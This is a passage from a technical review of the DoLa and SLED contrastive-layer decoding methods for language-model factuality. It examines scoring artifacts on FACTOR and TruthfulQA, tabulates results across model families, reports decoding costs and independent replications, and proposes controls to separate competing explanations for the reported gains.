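| Pythia 6.9B | 37.2 | 52.5 | 59.7 | 58.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 43.4 | 43.9 | 62.4 | 61.8 |
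| Llama 3 8B | 48.8 | 48.8 | 63.4 | 64.9 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 62.6 | 46.0 | 57.0 | 68.0 |

The added constant contains no information about any early layer, yet adding it reproduces almost all of the gain in the first four models. With softmax, DoLa still helps LLaMA 7B and Pythia, but not the others. Even these scores are biased in DoLa's favour, because Da Silva and colleagues report the settings that gave the best MC1.

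Zhang and colleagues knew about the missing softmax and left it out for greedy decoding too, to make the comparison fair. This raised greedy decoding's MC2 with the 7B Llama 2 base model from 43.4 to 59.4 and cut DoLa's lead from about 19 points to fewer than 4. The comparison between methods is therefore fairer, but the scoring still favors long answers for every method.

### The effect of excluding tokens

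SLED's cutoff sets every logit outside the top $k$ to a value such as −1000. This has little effect on greedy generation, because the selected token is almost always among the top few. The cutoff matters much more when a program scores a fixed answer, because a single token outside the top $k$ lowers the answer's total log-probability by about 1,000 nats, normally more than all its other tokens combined.

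Rashtchian and Juan confirm that SLED's multiple-choice results use the adjusted logits. On FACTOR, with $k$ set to 10, the method should therefore rank completions mainly by how few of their tokens fall outside the model's top ten. That rule doesn't depend on the early layers, and greedy decoding's scores don't use it. The paper doesn't report the obvious control of applying the top-ten cutoff without changing the remaining logits.

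Zhang and colleagues came close to testing the cutoff alone when they varied the evolution rate from 0.01 to 10 and the scale from 5 to 50 on part of FACTOR. They report good performance except at extreme rates such as 10. A rate of 0.01 barely changes the top logits, so any sizeable gain at that rate would have to come from the cutoff.

DoLa's cutoff also affects its scores. When Da Silva and colleagues removed it, LLaMA 7B scored 58.8% on the news part of FACTOR, compared with 62.5% with the cutoff and 58.5% without DoLa. On TruthfulQA, the cutoff instead lowered MC1 from 31.8% to 25.5%, slightly below the 25.7% without DoLa.

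### The target on its own

Using the latent target distribution directly as the model's output is the closest published test of whether that distribution is more accurate than the final layer's. For the 7B Llama 2 chat model, the table compares this method with ordinary output, full SLED and a simpler version that averages the rescaled logit differences.

| | FACTOR | TruthfulQA MC1 | TruthfulQA MC2 |
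|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output | 56.8 | 35.6 | 57.5 |
| Latent target alone | 63.6 | 25.2 | 51.1 |
| Averaged logit differences | 62.7 | 33.7 | 39.8 |
| SLED | 65.2 | 37.1 | 63.9 |

On TruthfulQA, the target by itself is much less accurate than the output it is supposed to improve. With the 13B chat model, for example, the target's MC1 is 27.1%, against 36.5% for the ordinary output. This is a harsh test, because the target gives zero probability to tokens with negative cosines, and one such token can ruin an otherwise good answer. Still, the result supports the decision to move the output only part of the way toward the target.

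On FACTOR, the simpler version achieves 71% of SLED's gain for the 7B model and 85% for the 13B model, so the cosine-based target adds fairly little there. If the simpler version also kept the cutoff, the cutoff could account for much of the gain it shares with SLED.

The choice of layers matters less for SLED than for DoLa. On a tenth of GSM8K, SLED did better with all 32 layers than with either half of them, and it still did well with a single early layer. When Chuang and colleagues fixed DoLa's early layer in advance, layer 10 was best on one sample of GSM8K problems and layer 2 on another.

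The ranking of the two methods also depends on the repetition penalty. DoLa tends to produce repetitive text in long answers, and its developers used a penalty of 1.2 to prevent this. On StrategyQA with the 13B Llama 2 base model, SLED scored 66.8% and DoLa 64.6% without a penalty. With a penalty of 1.2, SLED scored 60.9% and DoLa 67.2%. With the best penalty for each method, SLED scored about 2 points higher.

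### Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and Mistral

The second version of the SLED paper replaces the Llama models with newer ones and reports only multiple-choice results. The table shows a selection, including results for Mistral's Mixtral. All the models except the 27B base model and GPT-OSS are labelled "IT" (instruction-tuned), meaning their developers trained them further to follow instructions.

| | FACTOR, greedy | DoLa | SLED | MC1, greedy | DoLa | SLED |
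|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B IT | 37.2 | 16.5 | 55.0 | 33.3 | 36.5 | 36.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B IT | 50.2 | 10.8 | 66.2 | 37.0 | 36.1 | 45.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B IT | 66.0 | 47.4 | 73.8 | 41.1 | 33.2 | 47.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B base | 72.0 | 55.9 | 78.1 | 36.2 | 31.7 | 38.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 41.1 | 43.6 | 55.3 | 34.4 | 29.0 | 36.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B IT | 70.5 | 56.2 | 75.6 | 37.9 | 32.2 | 41.7 |

SLED beats greedy decoding on FACTOR in all 14 models, by 3.5 to 17.9 points. Within Gemma 3, the gain shrinks as the models get larger. The gain remains after instruction tuning, and on MC1 the 27B instruction-tuned model gains more than the base model.

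One of DoLa's FACTOR scores for the smaller Gemma models is 10.8%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the evaluation must systematically favour wrong completions. The most likely cause is how DoLa's cutoff interacts with the scoring. Beating DoLa on these models is therefore not evidence for SLED, and greedy decoding is the better baseline.

Some scores also changed between the two versions of the paper. For the instruction-tuned Mixtral, greedy decoding's MC1 score fell from 53.2% to 37.9%, and SLED's fell from 55.9% to 41.7%. SLED is ahead in both versions, but the changes in setup shifted the scores by several times its lead.

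### The cost in time

Rashtchian and Juan report that SLED takes about 4% longer to decode than DoLa. The slowdown relative to greedy decoding is much larger. On the 7B Llama 2 model, greedy decoding took 23.6 milliseconds per token, DoLa took 29.9, and SLED took 30.4 when adjusting five tokens. On the 70B model, the times were 82.6, 136.4 and 138.3, so SLED took 67% longer than greedy decoding.

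Most of the extra time comes from decoding every early layer. DoLa's developers decode fewer layers and measured an increase of only 1% to 8%. *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DoLa produced about 6% to 11% fewer tokens per second than greedy decoding on three sizes of Llama 2. The paper's own method, which uses the entropy of each token across layers, was somewhat faster than DoLa.

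### Independent tests of DoLa

Da Silva and colleagues ran DoLa on ten models from the Llama, Pythia, Mistral, OLMo and Qwen families. On FACTOR, LLaMA 7B improved from 58% to 63%, Pythia lost three points, and every other model changed by at most one point. These results and those on TruthfulQA suggest that DoLa's benefit is largely limited to a few early models.

*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) tested DoLa on open-ended answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using a new implementation because the official code doesn't support that model. On 200 TruthfulQA questions, all seven choices of layers did worse than greedy decoding, which scored 61%; the best scored 60%. That two-question gap is well within the noise, so it isn't evidence that DoLa does harm, but a gain like the 12 to 17 points reported for LLaMA would probably have been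 visible.

Asking the model to reason step by step raised the score on the same questions by 12 points. However, the scores depend heavily on which model judges the answers. Sun had three models judge the same greedy answers to all 817 questions, and they accepted 61%, 51% and 39%. Having the model criticise and revise its own answers raised the score by 3.1 points under one judge and lowered it by 3.9 under another. The original DoLa and SLED papers each used a version of GPT-3 trained to judge TruthfulQA answers, and OpenAI no longer offers it.

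*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines confident errors, which are wrong answers whose tokens have an average probability of at least 95%. On 4,422 factual questions, DoLa reduced these from 324 to 297 in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and kept 97.1% of the correct answers. If the model normally gets about half the questions right, DoLa lost more than 60 correct answers, over twice the reduction of 27 in confident errors.

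DoLa can do little about such errors because it considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability. Once one token has more than 91% of the probability, this cutoff excludes every alternative.

None of these three studies tests SLED. Later methods mainly change which layers to compare or how to combine them. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) uses attention to choose DoLa's early layer. Dynamic Focus Decoding varies the strength of the adjustment based on how much the layers' distributions differ, and is one of several successors listed in the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026). He and colleagues compared their regression method with DoLa on Qwen2.5, Mistral and Llama 3.1. They ran DoLa separately on the lower and upper halves of the layers so that the result wouldn't depend on one choice of layers.

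### Wrong answers that rise late

Both methods rely on later layers favouring the truth, but a late rise is not specific to true answers. Huang and colleagues used the logit lens on confident answers from Mistral-7B. The gap between the top two logits stayed near zero until about 85% of the way through the network, then grew to more than 4, for both right and wrong answers. Some similarity is unavoidable because they selected only answers that end with high confidence, but the gap could still have grown at different depths for right and wrong answers.

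In more than a third of these errors, the correct token ranked below 50th at the output, outside the top 5 to 20 tokens that SLED usually adjusts. Linear probes didn't find the correct answer in the hidden states either. For such errors there may be no knowledge to recover, but they made up only about 5% to 16% of the wrong answers from the instruction-tuned models in the study.

Da Silva and colleagues tracked the probabilities of correct and incorrect TruthfulQA answers through the layers and found that both start to rise at the same layer. They conclude that contrasting with an earlier layer is fairly uninformative. This doesn't quite follow from the timing alone, because one answer's probability can still rise more than the other's. But if both have the same tiny probability at the early layer, subtracting that layer's log-probabilities doesn't change their final ranking.

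*PruneCD* (2025) found a case close to this extreme in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The early predictions that DoLa used had an average entropy of 11.75, compared with 1.37 for the final output. Assuming these figures are in nats, the maximum for the model's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens is 11.76, so the early predictions were almost completely flat. Subtracting a flat prediction changes nothing, which would explain why DoLa has little effect on this kind of model.

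### Whether a better readout would help

The logit lens may itself cause the flatness. The published formulas for DoLa and SLED do not include a final normalisation of the early state, and leaving it out flattens early predictions. Normalising every state would be a simple first correction.

Other readout errors can change the result in arbitrary ways. Write $z_l^*$ for the logits that a perfect readout would give at layer $l$, and $\varepsilon_l$ for the lens's error. The change that both methods use is then

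$$z_L - z_l = (z_L - z_l^*) - \varepsilon_l$$

Suppose that the toy model has already reached its final logits of 2.0, 1.8 and 0 at layer $l$, but the lens gives Vancouver a logit of 2.5. Although the later layers change nothing, DoLa ranks Vancouver below both alternatives, and SLED's target gives it no probability. The error helps here because Vancouver is the wrong answer, but the same error would also demote a correct one. SLED averages over layers, which removes such errors only if they differ from layer to layer.

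A tuned lens would reduce these errors, but it predicts common words when the hidden state is uninformative, so subtracting its prediction in those cases would mostly penalise those words. Because the lens is trained to match the final output, it could also hide part of the change that SLED uses. But if the lens learned the popular association between British Columbia and Vancouver, the remaining change might show more clearly what the later layers add. Nobody seems to have published a test of DoLa or SLED with a tuned lens.

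*PruneCD* instead gets its weaker prediction by removing a few layers, such as 6, 7, 9 and 12, and running the rest of the model, so the prediction still passes through the last layers and the normal output step. The paper finds that these predictions are worse than the full model's but still informative. Contrasting the two then measures what the removed layers contribute, rather than how the prediction develops with depth.

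### Three explanations for the gains

Apart from the scoring problems, a real improvement could come from knowledge added by the later layers, from a general penalty on common words and stock phrases, or from a change in how sharp the distribution is. Replacing the early prediction with a control should give a different result under each explanation.

| Explanation | Control | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
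| Knowledge from later layers | Use the early prediction from an unrelated prompt | The gain disappears |
| Penalty on common tokens | Use the early layer's average prediction over many prompts | The gain remains |
| Sharper or flatter distribution | Change only the temperature or the cutoff | The gain remains |

A change in sharpness can't improve greedy generation, because it leaves the top token the same, but it can change which of several fixed answers is most probable. Suppose there are two possible tokens at each step, and one answer has token probabilities of 0.6 and 0.6 while another has 0.95 and 0.4. The second answer is more probable, at 0.38 compared with 0.36. Halving the temperature makes the first more probable, at 0.48 compared with 0.31, without adding any information.

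Both methods can change the sharpness of the output distribution by themselves. If the early logits are half the final logits, DoLa's scores are also half the final logits, which is equivalent to doubling the temperature. SLED can sharpen the output even when the early layer's prediction is flat. In the toy example, such a layer gives a target of 65% Vancouver and 35% Victoria, and an update with a rate of 1 raises Vancouver's probability from 51% to 57%.

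The fall in refusals fits the second explanation. The TruthfulQA prompt contains the phrase "I have no comment", and early layers often already predict words copied from the prompt, so DoLa makes them less likely. But when Chuang and colleagues picked the early layer at random for each token, accuracy fell below that of ordinary decoding, which is evidence against this explanation. A general penalty on common words should keep most of its benefit when the layer is chosen at random, although switching layers at every token might add enough noise to cancel that benefit.

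The best evidence for recovered knowledge comes from short factual questions that the model answers in its own words, where neither the cutoff nor the missing softmax should matter much. Zhang and colleagues tested SLED on three such sets, HotpotQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose by 1.3 to 3.2 points in the 7B Llama 2 chat model and by 0.3 to 1.5 points in the 13B. These gains are much smaller than the headline figure. Exact matching also rewards shorter or more conventional wording, so some of the gains may not reflect better knowledge.
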